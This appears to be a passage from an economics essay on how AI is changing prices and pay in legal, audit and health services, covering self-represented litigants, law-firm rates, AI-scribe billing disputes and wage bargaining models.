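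The result depends on several assumptions. The work that leaves must be more sensitive to price than the work that stays. In the model, the less sensitive work consists of matters on which clients forbid AI, but the researchers have no data showing that the clients who pay the most are more likely to forbid it. The premium firm must also charge everyone the same rate and keep its own use of AI unchanged. If it adopts more AI, its costs fall and its service improves, so its rate could rise or fall. The model also holds the rivals' fee and the total amount of outside work constant. If AI led the rivals to cut their fees, the premium firm might also lose some of its takeover work and have less room to raise its rate.

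### Self-representation in federal court

American federal courts record whether each party in a case has a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues used these records for 89 of the 94 court districts. They left out four districts in American territories and one in Florida, where several hundred thousand people had sued the manufacturer 3M over earplugs, mostly on short forms and without lawyers.

From 2005 to 2022, between 9.5 and 12.1 percent of civil cases not brought by prisoners had at least one party without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4 percent in fiscal 2023. It then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025.

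To separate this rise from other changes in the courts, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing it with the trend in prisoners' petitions in the same districts. A new filing fee or a backlog in one district would affect both groups, so its effect should mostly cancel out. Compared with 2022, the non-prisoner share rose relative to the prisoner share by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 points in 2024 and 6.6 points in 2025. The 2025 figure is larger than the 5.2-point rise in the non-prisoner share alone because more prisoners had lawyers than before. The gap between the two groups was already changing slowly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and removing that trend reduces the 2025 estimate to 5.7 points.

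Prisoners are an imperfect comparison, because about 90 percent of their cases already had a party without a lawyer and that share had little room to rise. Comparing types of lawsuit is more convincing. Self-representation grew most where people have to write their own complaint, the document that starts a case. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26 to 38 percent in civil rights cases and from 11 to 21 percent in other cases under federal statutes. In appeals over Social Security benefits, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims, the share fell from 6 to 4 percent. Filings in California's small-claims courts, which use a one-page form, did not rise.

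These court records don't show who used AI. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used writing style to flag complaints that AI had probably helped to draft, with a threshold based on complaints from before generative AI. In civil rights and other statutory cases, it flagged a net 13.9 percent of the newer complaints that were not on standard forms. Flagged complaints cited more legal sources and came disproportionately from people suing for the first time. In federal civil cases as a whole, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 to 16.94 percent, an increase that makes up about a third of the later share. If flagged complaints were equally common in other cases, they would account for less than half of that increase, but a style test probably misses many AI-drafted complaints that people rewrote themselves.

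Lawyers did not lose work overall. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, the number of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party grew by 86 percent, to 41,377, while other non-prisoner cases grew by 21 percent, to 205,232. Household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1 percent above its earlier trend in 2025, although most of that gap opened in 2021. This fits the part of the model in which AI brings in people who would otherwise have given up. The spending totals don't measure how many of the new filers would have hired a lawyer.

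Federal courts also hear only a small part of American civil disputes. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) puts the number of civil cases in state courts at twenty million a year, with at least one self-represented party in about three quarters of them. In 2013, 98 percent of tenants facing eviction in New York had no lawyer. AI could hardly increase self-representation among these tenants, but it might help them defend themselves better.

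### Company lawyers and the largest firms

There is little sign that companies have used AI to build larger legal departments. Among lawyers employed by private organizations, the share working outside law firms rose from 22.8 percent in 2010 to 28.7 percent in 2019, and was 29.0 percent in 2024. Zhang and colleagues also compared 19 industries and found that those that adopted AI faster did not tend to hire more in-house lawyers. However, the employment data end in 2024, and a department that uses AI may do more work without hiring anyone. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) cites two software companies that sell to lawyers and differ on how AI is affecting law firms in 2026. Clio reports that AI is increasing the hours lawyers bill, while Everlaw reports that in-house teams are using AI to cut spending on outside lawyers.

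Revenue at the 100 highest-earning American law firms grew by 13.0 percent in 2025, while billable hours at the 50 of them for which Thomson Reuters has data grew by only 0.1 percent. Hourly rates rose by about 9 percent at the top firms and 7.3 percent across a wider group. Midsize firms, which charge less, increased their hours by about 5 percent in the second half of the year. The revenue figure includes foreign offices and fees that don't depend on hours, so its growth doesn't have to equal the growth in rates plus hours.

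These figures partly match the model, in which routine work moves to cheaper firms and premium rates rise. But the model also predicts that the premium firm's revenue will fall if the total amount of legal work stays the same, since both its hours and its profit fall. Revenue growth must therefore have come at least partly from something else, such as more demand for legal work. Companies were also moving work to cheaper firms before generative AI. Hours in patent and tax work, areas where AI scores relatively well on a legal benchmark, were already declining by 2022.

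Average rates can also rise without any client paying more for the same work. Suppose a firm sells 50 hours at $1,200 and 50 hours at $800, for an average of $1,000. If it loses 30 of the cheaper hours, its average rises to $1,086. Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot separate this effect from a real price increase.

The model also implies that firms competing for work that is easy to move have the strongest reason to adopt AI. In a survey, the ten firms that junior lawyers rated highest for AI integration earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, against $1.61 million for the lowest-rated group. The correlation is weak and covers only 41 firms, and junior lawyers' impressions are poor evidence of how much AI saves.

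How firms bill their clients affects who gets the saving from AI. Suppose a contract takes ten hours at $600 an hour, for a bill of $6,000. If AI cuts the work to six hours, the bill falls to $3,600, unless the firm keeps it at $6,000 by raising its rate to $1,000. A fixed fee leaves the saving with the firm, as in the garage studio's contract with the city. LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026) reports that British firms are charging fixed or value-based fees for a growing share of their work. LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have asked their outside lawyers why faster work has not led to lower bills.

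### How often AI finishes a legal job

Companies still buy so much legal work partly because AI rarely completes a complicated job without a mistake. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, created the Legal Agent Benchmark to measure this. In each task, an AI system must use a set of files to produce a document, such as a report on a company's contracts, that meets a long list of requirements.

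In the November 2026 results of Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3 percent of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 27 percent of the 120 tasks. If mistakes were spread at random, a model with that accuracy would meet all the requirements of a 35-requirement task only 27 percent of the time. The model's draft costs about $10 and takes half an hour, but a lawyer still has to find what it missed.

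In a second version of the test, a document also gets no credit if it contains a false statement that would mislead a reader on an important point. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reports a best score of 20.8 percent, from OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the individual requirements, 96.0 percent against 94.4, but averaged 1.68 such false statements per task and scored only 8.9 percent.

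These are demanding standards, and many human lawyers' first drafts would probably fail them too. Zhang and colleagues report that the best AI score on the benchmark rose quickly, from about 7 percent in May 2026 to 25 percent in October. The benchmark may help explain why companies had not moved more work in-house by 2024, but it is a poor guide to what they will do in 2027.

### Audit, tax and consulting fees

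In 2025, KPMG International, the coordinating body for one of the world's largest groups of audit firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on the savings from AI and threatened to hire another firm if the fee did not fall substantially. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* reports that the fee fell 14 percent, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for the 2025 audit.

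Besides citing AI, KPMG pointed out that its accounts were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton had known the business for years. The percentage also depends partly on the exchange rate, since KPMG would have paid in pounds. KPMG was an unusually well-informed customer, because its chief financial officer, Michaela Peisger, who led the talks, had spent many years as an audit partner. Most companies know far less about their auditor's costs, though they can also threaten to leave.

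The case doesn't seem typical. Ideagen Audit Analytics, which tracks audit fees, found in a survey published in November 2025 that average fees had risen over the previous year in every European country but one. KPMG argued that developing and running AI systems can add to costs, and Grant Thornton said its fees cover its staff and technology. Average fees can also rise because companies grow or their accounts become more complicated, so the survey doesn't show that auditors kept savings from AI.

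Data for 2026 are thinner, and they don't show falling prices either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the prices American households paid for tax preparation and other accounting services rose 4.1 percent in the year to July 2026. Prices for haircuts and other personal care services, which AI has hardly changed, rose 4.4 percent. The accounting index comes from a small sample and is volatile (it jumped 11.8 percent in May alone), so the small difference between the two figures isn't meaningful. tED magazine's *Producer Price Index Remains Unchanged in July* lists management consulting among the services whose producer prices rose that month, but one month's increase can't show whether clients are getting more for their money.

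### Which customers have gained

The customers who have gained most so far are probably companies that can take their work elsewhere. The largest American law firms charge more than $1,000 an hour, and other firms charge about $600. At those rates, a company that moves a 100-hour matter to a cheaper firm saves about $40,000, or $28,000 if the cheaper firm needs 20 percent more hours. Even the smaller saving is about 28 percent, twice KPMG's discount. However, companies could already switch firms before AI, and no one has shown how many switched because AI had made the cheaper firms good enough.

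People who could not afford a lawyer can now file a lawsuit with much less effort. That is valuable only if some of them win, and Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often than others. Fees have not generally fallen for households that still hire a lawyer or an accountant. Clients who need a premium firm for a takeover or a major lawsuit have probably gained least, because they have few alternatives and the top firms raised their rates by about 9 percent in 2025.

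## Prices in health care

Insurers and government programs pay American doctors and hospitals mostly from fee schedules, so providers that cut costs with AI can keep the savings until the fees change. Each fee belongs to a billing code, which depends on the patient information in the medical record. Software that makes records easier to write also tends to make them more detailed, and a more detailed record can support a higher-paying code. AI can therefore lower the cost of providing a visit while raising its price.

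The clearest example is the AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. The U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

### From the conversation to the bill

Suppose a doctor sees a patient whose diabetes and high blood pressure are both under control. She checks both conditions and renews the prescriptions. When she writes her note at the end of a long day, she mentions only the blood pressure.

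Doctors bill office visits by established patients under five codes, from 99211 for the simplest to 99215 for the most complex. Since 2021 the code has depended on either the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the length of the visit. One stable long-term illness generally supports 99213, while two illnesses with prescriptions to manage support 99214. Suppose an insurer pays $90 for 99213 and $125 for 99214. The $35 difference is within the range of $10 to $40 that Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives as an example for neighboring codes.

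If the doctor uses scribe software, it records the conversation and drafts a note covering both illnesses, which she checks and signs. A human coder or a coding program assigns a billing code based on the note, the clinic sends the claim, and the insurer pays the fee for that code.

| | Doctor writes the note | AI scribe drafts the note |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses in the note | High blood pressure | High blood pressure and diabetes |
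| Doctor's time on the note | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Billing code | 99213 | 99214 |
| Fee | $90 | $125 |
| Patient's share, at 20 percent | $18 | $25 |

The two minutes saved match the result of a study that GAO cites, in which scribes cut documentation time by 20 percent. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, the health economist Hannah Neprash puts the cost of a scribe at $300 to $500 per user per month. The clinic recovers that cost if it bills 9 to 15 visits a month at the higher code instead of the lower one.

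The higher bill in this example is legitimate because the doctor managed both illnesses. But suppose the patient had only mentioned an old back problem and the doctor had done nothing about it. If her note listed the back problem as a condition she had assessed, and this raised the billing code, the insurer would be paying for work that nobody did. This is called upcoding. The insurer would receive the same code in both cases.

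### Billing after doctors adopt scribes

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco's health system between January 2023 and April 2025. The health system offered its doctors an AI scribe, and 698 of the 1,565 used one. The researchers compared these doctors with the rest using a difference-in-differences design. They measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, assigns to each service and multiplies by a dollar rate.

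Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than the comparison predicted and saw 0.80 more patients, which UCSF reports as gains of 5.8 percent in RVUs and 2.8 percent in visits. Insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims. At Medicare's rates, the extra billing is worth $3,044 a year per doctor.

About half of the increase therefore came from seeing more patients and half from billing more per visit. The increase per visit averaged only 0.04 RVUs, or about $1.30, as if one visit in 27 had moved from the $90 code to the $125 code. The yearly gain is less than the $3,600 to $6,000 that a scribe costs at Neprash's prices, although private insurers usually pay more than Medicare.

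The doctors volunteered, so they may differ from those who declined. This is less of a concern because their billing had followed the same trend as their colleagues' before they adopted the scribe. The researchers could not tell whether the higher billing per visit came from more services or from different coding. They also work for the university whose health system they studied, which collects the extra revenue, and a gift from Ken and Kathy Hao paid for part of the work.

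Companies that sell scribes report much larger gains. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a case study of a health system that used a scribe from the company Suki. Visits billed at level 4 rose by 7 percent and visits billed at level 5 rose by 5 percent, which brought in $1,004 more per provider each month, four times the gain at UCSF. According to Bruce's *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (2026), the institute, which evaluates health technology, repeated this figure in October 2026 when it again concluded that scribes and billing tools raise costs.

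Estimates of the time scribes save vary even more. The institute estimates about two hours per doctor per year. At two minutes a visit, a UCSF doctor with 29 visits a week would save almost an hour a week. If the lower figure is right, the clinic has hardly any labor savings to pass on, and higher revenue becomes the main financial reason to buy a scribe.

Trilliant Health, a research company, examined claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose at all six, by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and up to 20 points for new ones. But scribes only began to spread quickly toward the end of this period, the billing rules changed in 2021, and the analysis had no comparison group without scribes. Nationwide, the share of doctors' office visits billed under code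 99214 also rose, from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023.

Trilliant argues that fraud is unlikely, because it would require a conspiracy among the companies that make the tools or among doctors at unrelated health systems. That argument is weak because companies competing for the same customers could each design a tool that looks for higher codes without coordinating, and Trilliant accepts that some have promoted their products as a way to earn more. Trilliant advises hospitals, insurers and drug makers, so it has clients on both sides of the dispute.

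### The insurers' estimate

The largest estimate comes from Blue Health Intelligence, which analyzes data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers. It found that AI-assisted coding had added $2.3 billion to spending in three years, with $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, according to HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). The insurers pay these claims, and evidence of inflated coding helps them justify paying less.

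Insurers usually pay hospitals a fixed fee per admission that depends on the diagnosis and is higher if the patient has complications. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) calculates what admissions in 2024–2025 would have cost if the share with complications had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. Suppose a simple admission costs $10,000 and a complicated one $15,000. If the complicated share rises from 50 to 55 percent, 100 admissions cost $25,000 more, and the method attributes all of that to coding, even if patients really became sicker.

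The researchers therefore looked for hospitals where trends in diagnoses and treatment had diverged. The clearest case was a type of anemia caused by heavy bleeding, diagnosed in maternity wards. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions between 2022 and 2025, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. At other hospitals the diagnosis barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.2 percent. The fast-growing hospitals may at first have been catching up with the rest, but they ended well above them. Some of the contrast arises because the researchers chose these hospitals for their rapid growth in the diagnosis.

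One Blue Cross insurer then checked patients' charts at a hospital system where coding had grown unusually fast. Fewer than 20 percent of the maternity cases with this diagnosis met the clinical criteria for it. This is the strongest evidence of upcoding in the analysis, but it comes from one extreme hospital system and from an insurer with a financial interest. The diagnosis added only an estimated $22 million to spending.

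The researchers inferred AI's role from the timing and from vendors' announcements, without observing which hospitals used it. Coding intensity had also been rising for years without AI. Trilliant cites an estimate that upcoding of hospital stays added $14.6 billion to payments in 2019, before hospitals had generative AI. Even by the insurers' calculation, coding explains only about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

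*AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) describes a second Blue Cross study, which put the added cost of hospital stays at $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Blue Cross insurers cover more than 100 million people, so this is less than $10 per person over two years. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial blockage rose by 55 percent and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33 percent. Anemia diagnoses also rose, without an increase in transfusions.

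### Better records or inflated codes

Hospitals reply that their notes now record work that doctors were already doing. Companies that make the tools say the same and argue that AI is correcting years of incomplete notes, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). Shawn Stack of HFMA, a health care finance association, adds that doctors often treat anemia after childbirth with iron or just monitor it. So a missing transfusion doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong.

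The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that patients really are sicker, because the population is aging and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It cites the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, which rose about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. But the index is based on hospitals' billing categories, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients' health had not changed.

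Even people with a stake in the dispute accept that correct coding and upcoding each explain part of the increase. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, a vice president at the Blue Cross association, conceded that some of the increase may be correct coding but thought upcoding more likely. In Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the health economist Christopher Whaley says that many newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate, while others raise the payment without changing the patient's care.

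Claims data alone can't settle the question. The most direct test would be for independent reviewers to compare a random sample of recordings with the resulting notes and codes. If doctors are now getting credit for work they always did, the recordings should support most of the higher codes. But GAO notes that some tools may not keep recordings.

Other records could help check diagnoses. A blood test shows whether a new mother is anemic, whatever treatment she receives. Pharmacy records could show how incomplete the old notes were, since a patient who collected insulin every month but had no diabetes diagnosis in her claims was probably undercoded. A health system could separate AI's effect from other changes by giving AI scribes to randomly chosen doctors first.

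In July 2026 GAO judged the effect of AI scribes on health spending to be uncertain and found few independent studies of their accuracy. *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence* (McDill, 2026) describes a University of Minnesota study, due to finish in December 2026, that compares Medicare claims before and after health systems adopted scribes. The foundation of the National Institute for Health Care Management is funding it. The study can show how much of any increase in spending comes from more visits and how much from higher billing codes, but not whether the higher codes are accurate, because claims don't contain the conversation between doctor and patient.

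### How insurers have responded

Some insurers now lower the code themselves, a practice called downcoding. In October 2025 Cigna began reducing many level 4 and level 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky 2025, *Policy brief*). In the earlier example, the doctor would receive $90 instead of $125 and would have to appeal for the other $35. If an appeal takes $40 of staff time, the clinic loses money by filing it, even if the higher code was right.

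Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after doctors objected and state regulators began to examine them. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

Insurers and providers are in the same contest over prior authorization, the insurer's approval that a doctor needs before some treatments. Each round costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, according to the Peterson institute. AI can make each round cheaper, but people from both sides told the institute that automated exchanges were multiplying, much as cheaper legal work can lead both sides in a lawsuit to file more. The institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

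Insurers can also cut the fees themselves. Suppose clinics bill half their visits at $125 and half at $90, for an average of $107.50. If scribes raise the share billed at $125 to 60 percent, the average becomes $111, and cutting both fees by about 3 percent brings it back to $107.50. But a clinic without a scribe still bills only half its visits at the higher fee, so its average falls to about $104. Small, rural and independent providers are the least likely to have these tools, so a general cut would hurt them most. Participants at the institute's workshop generally supported lowering prices. One proposal would cut fees only for practices whose coding suddenly shifted toward higher-paid visits.

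Such a cut can be reasonable even if every new code is accurate. Insurers and doctors agreed on the old fees when many notes were incomplete, so complete notes raise total payments for the same care.

### Paying per patient

Under a fixed payment per patient, the same scribe could save money. Suppose a clinic receives $600 a year for each patient, regardless of how many visits it bills or at what level. Billing at a higher level earns it nothing extra, so the scribe is worth buying only if the time it saves is worth more than its price. The clinic still keeps the saving until the insurer negotiates a lower payment or a rival clinic accepts one.

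Most fixed payments per patient are higher for sicker patients, which brings back the incentive to record more diagnoses. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that receive a fixed amount from Medicare for each member, and more for members with more recorded diagnoses. When Riverside Health in Virginia adopted an AI scribe, the number of diagnoses per visit that raise these payments rose by 14 percent, according to the company that sold the scribe. Insurers gain from the extra diagnoses, and providers share the gain only if their contracts allow it. The American Hospital Association, which has an interest in publicizing the problem, cites a federal advisory commission's estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

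If Medicare based payments only on facts that software can't change, such as age, clinics would lose money on sicker patients and have a reason to avoid them. Medicare instead lowers payments to all Medicare Advantage plans to offset the rise in coded diagnoses, which penalizes plans that code fewer.

Dai and colleagues suggest that fuller records could also lead to earlier treatment of chronic illness, which could lower long-run costs where payment rewards prevention, but they have not measured any savings. So far the argument for combining scribes with fixed payments is based on incentives, and most studies of actual billing cover doctors and hospitals that earn more when they record more.

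### What patients pay

AI doesn't appear to have lowered any price American patients pay for care. Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) cites a projection from about two years earlier that AI could cut health spending by 5 to 10 percent within five years. Suhas Gondi, a doctor and health care executive, told Axios that efficiency gains in health care generally become profit unless competition forces providers to lower their prices. In many places, a few large hospital groups and insurers control the market.

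Some patients are probably paying slightly more. Patients who owe a percentage of the fee pay more when a visit is billed at a higher code, and Medicare copays are higher for higher-level visits. Insurers that expect more intensive coding can raise premiums for everyone, including people who never see a doctor with a scribe. Neprash also warns that a scribe could turn a preventive checkup, which insurance usually covers in full, into a visit about a medical problem. The patient might not find out until the bill arrives.

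Price statistics could miss increases that occur when a clinic bills the same visit under a higher-priced code. An index that tracks the fee for each code stays flat, even though the patient's share has risen from $18 to $25.

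## What AI does to service workers' pay and bargaining power

In the tutoring example, the price of a lesson climbed back to its old level relative to goods because the tutor's pay kept rising by 2 percent a year. In Baumol's model, service pay rises because workers could leave for better jobs, as the barber could have become a baker. If AI takes over many of the jobs service workers could move to, their employers have less reason to give them raises. Services could then stop getting more expensive even if service workers became no more productive.

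### The wage as a bargain

Economists often describe pay as a split of what a worker and an employer gain by dealing with each other:

w = b + β·(v − b)

Here w is the hourly wage, b is the worker's outside option and v is what an hour of the work is worth to the employer. The gain from the deal is v − b, and β is the worker's share of it. Suppose a physiotherapist's work brings a clinic $50 an hour, and she could earn $30 an hour in an office job. If she and the clinic split the $20 gain evenly, β is 0.5 and she earns $40 an hour.

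AI can change her pay even if it does none of her work. If it takes over so much office work that her best alternative job pays only $15 an hour, her wage falls to $32.50. AI could also raise her wage by making her the bottleneck in treatment. If it reads scans, plans exercises and does the paperwork for almost nothing, patients have more money left for the hands-on treatment that only she can give. If that raises the value of an hour of her work to $90, she earns $60.

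| | Outside option | Value of an hour | Wage | Clinic keeps | Her share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30 | $50 | $40.00 | $10.00 | 80% |
| AI takes over other jobs | $15 | $50 | $32.50 | $17.50 | 65% |
| She becomes the bottleneck | $30 | $90 | $60.00 | $30.00 | 67% |
| Both | $15 | $90 | $52.50 | $37.50 | 58% |

When only her outside option falls, an hour of treatment costs the clinic 19 percent less because her bargaining position is weaker, although she does the same work. The clinic keeps the $7.50 it saves unless it passes the saving on to patients.

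If a health worker becomes the bottleneck and her pay rises 50 percent, from $40 to $60 an hour, the cost disease continues in the part of the service that AI can't do. Her work could also become more valuable because AI lets her treat more patients. If she treats 80 percent more patients an hour, she can earn $60 an hour while the labor cost of each treatment falls from $40 to about $33.

The formula also shows how the cost disease could weaken without ending. If v and b both double over 35 years, as they would with 2 percent yearly growth, her pay doubles too. If v doubles but b stays at $30, her pay rises 63 percent, to $65.

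So far the example has assumed that the clinic can't replace the physiotherapist. If it could hire someone equally good for $34, it would pay her no more than that, however much patients pay, and her wage would fall to $32. If a robot could do her work for $20, she would take the $30 office job instead. If that job no longer existed and her best alternative paid $15, she would stay at the clinic for $17.50. Doing the bottleneck task therefore raises her pay only if few other people, and no machines, can do it.

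### Will human work become scarce or crowded?

In *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, Danco (2025) expects work that only people can do to become much more expensive. Following Baumol, Danco reasons that technicians who can earn $150 an hour installing air conditioning in data centers won't repair a family's air conditioner for less. The essay appeared on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has an interest in optimism about AI.

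Danco expects something similar within single jobs, and quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel speculated that when AI does 99 percent of a job, the person who does the last 1 percent may earn far more than before, because the job can't be finished without them. He thought this would help radiologists more than the people who watch for mistakes in robotaxis, because radiologists train for years and almost any driver could do the robotaxi job. The higher pay would disappear once AI could do the last 1 percent.

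In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, almost all income would have gone to workers if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950.

One objection to Danco's essay is that it assumes there will be new, well-paid jobs. If AI removes many jobs and creates few, the people who lose them will apply for whatever work is left and push its pay down. Governments could protect some jobs by requiring a person to sign off on what AI does, as Danco predicts, but customers would object to paying for the sign-off.

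Pay for work that AI can't do rises only if spending on it grows faster than the number of people doing it. Suppose a town has 100 home carers who share $4,000 an hour in wages, or $40 each. If 50 former office workers also become carers and families spend no more than before, each carer earns about $27. Families would have to spend 50% more to keep the wage at $40.

That makes Danco's prediction more plausible if AI spreads slowly than if it replaces a large part of the workforce within a few years. It is also more plausible for jobs that take a long time to learn. An accountant needs years to become a nurse but could start walking dogs tomorrow, and Danco uses dog walking as an example of a service that will become more expensive.

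### When pay rises but the labor share falls

Pay and the labor share can move in opposite directions, as in the café with the better coffee machine. The physiotherapist gets a smaller share of the value of her work in all three AI cases in the table, but her pay falls in only one.

Across the economy, average hourly pay equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour. The American labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, so output per hour had to grow by 16 percent to keep pay from falling. It grew by much more. Autor and Kausik estimate that when technology lowers the American labor share by 1 percent, it also raises output enough to increase wages by 2.4 percent. They found an effect in the same direction in eleven other rich countries.

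Their result assumes competitive markets. They warn that if the labor share falls because firms use market power or take rents from workers, pay falls too. The physiotherapist's pay falls this way when she loses her outside option, because the clinic gets a larger share of the same output.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives two thresholds for the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI, which measures how easily AI can replace people. When the amount of AI grows by 1 percent, wages change by

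(1 − α − ρ)·s percent

Here α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings, and s is AI's share of what labor and AI earn together. The elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is σ, and ρ is 1 − 1/σ. The term (1 − α)·s is the gain from higher output per worker, and ρ·s is the loss from AI replacing people. The labor share falls if σ is above 1, but wages fall only if σ is above 1/α. Yango sets s at 0.206 and α at 0.33, so the threshold for wages is about 3. The table shows what the formulas give with these values for a 10 percent increase in AI, with working hours and other capital unchanged.

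| Elasticity between labor and AI | Output | Wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4% | +1.4% | 0 |
| 2 | +1.4% | +0.35% | −1.0% |
| 3 | +1.4% | about 0 | −1.4% |
| 5 | +1.4% | −0.3% | −1.6% |

Yango uses an elasticity of substitution of 2 and considers values above 3 implausible because earlier estimates are lower. But those estimates are for machines that could do only parts of most jobs. AI that can do a whole job is a much closer substitute for the worker.

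The speed of automation matters as well. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models an economy in which machines keep taking over tasks but people always have some left. In the long run, wages grow at the rate

(G − a)/σ

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by 3 percent a year. If capital and output both grow by 5 percent a year, wages grow by 4 percent and the labor share slowly falls. If they grow by only 2 percent, wages fall by 2 percent a year until people earn no more than it would cost a machine to do their work. Under these assumptions, wages rise while the labor share falls whenever capital and output grow by between 3 and 6 percent a year.

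Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate of automation in American business has been 1.7 percent a year since 1950. If AI raised that rate to 10 percent, capital and output would have to grow by more than 10 percent a year for wages to keep rising.

### Pay and hiring since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links official records of pay and hours to a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including accountants, teachers and customer support staff. By the end of 2024, workers who used chatbots had fared almost exactly the same in pay and hours as similar workers who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent, and even people who used chatbots every day and reported large time savings earned no more.

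Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks for the same employer. Pay can stay flat if employers don't notice this extra work, or if they notice it but workers can't make them pay for it.

After chatbots appeared, workers who used them were more likely than others to switch occupations, often into IT support or office work that requires no formal qualification. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Chatbots may have improved their outside options by helping them do work they hadn't trained for, but ambitious people may also be more likely to both try new tools and look for better jobs.

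These results have two limits. If AI worsens the outside options of workers in an occupation, it holds down pay for all of them, so comparing chatbot users with their colleagues can't detect the effect. The data also end in December 2024, and AI systems can now complete much longer tasks on their own.

More recent American data show a change in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

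Young workers in jobs exposed to AI did not leave or lose those jobs more often than others, but employers hired fewer of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Base pay grew at about the same rate in exposed and other jobs, and changes in starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link to AI exposure. The pay data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

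The researchers don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. When they adjust for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed jobs falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. Some occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT's release. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the team's summary, adds that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, mainly because of differences in education, health care and public administration. Many of the services that Baumol worried about are in those industries, so the ADP figures may be a poor guide to them.

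Fewer openings can weaken the bargaining power of people who still have jobs, because an experienced worker who asks for a raise needs another employer who would hire her. Hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 for all ages, in occupations exposed to AI and in those that aren't. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services had together cut jobs over three years, although the economy grew. These industries normally add jobs outside recessions. The trend began well before recent advances in AI, so AI can't be its only cause.

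The lack of movement in pay may hide increases in some jobs and decreases in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how pay depends on which tasks a technology removes. If AI takes over a paralegal's simple filing, fewer people may hold the job, but those who do will be more expert and earn more. If AI takes over the legal research, people with less training can do the rest, and the job may pay less. Pay may also just be slow to adjust.

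### Tax advisers who plan to keep the gain

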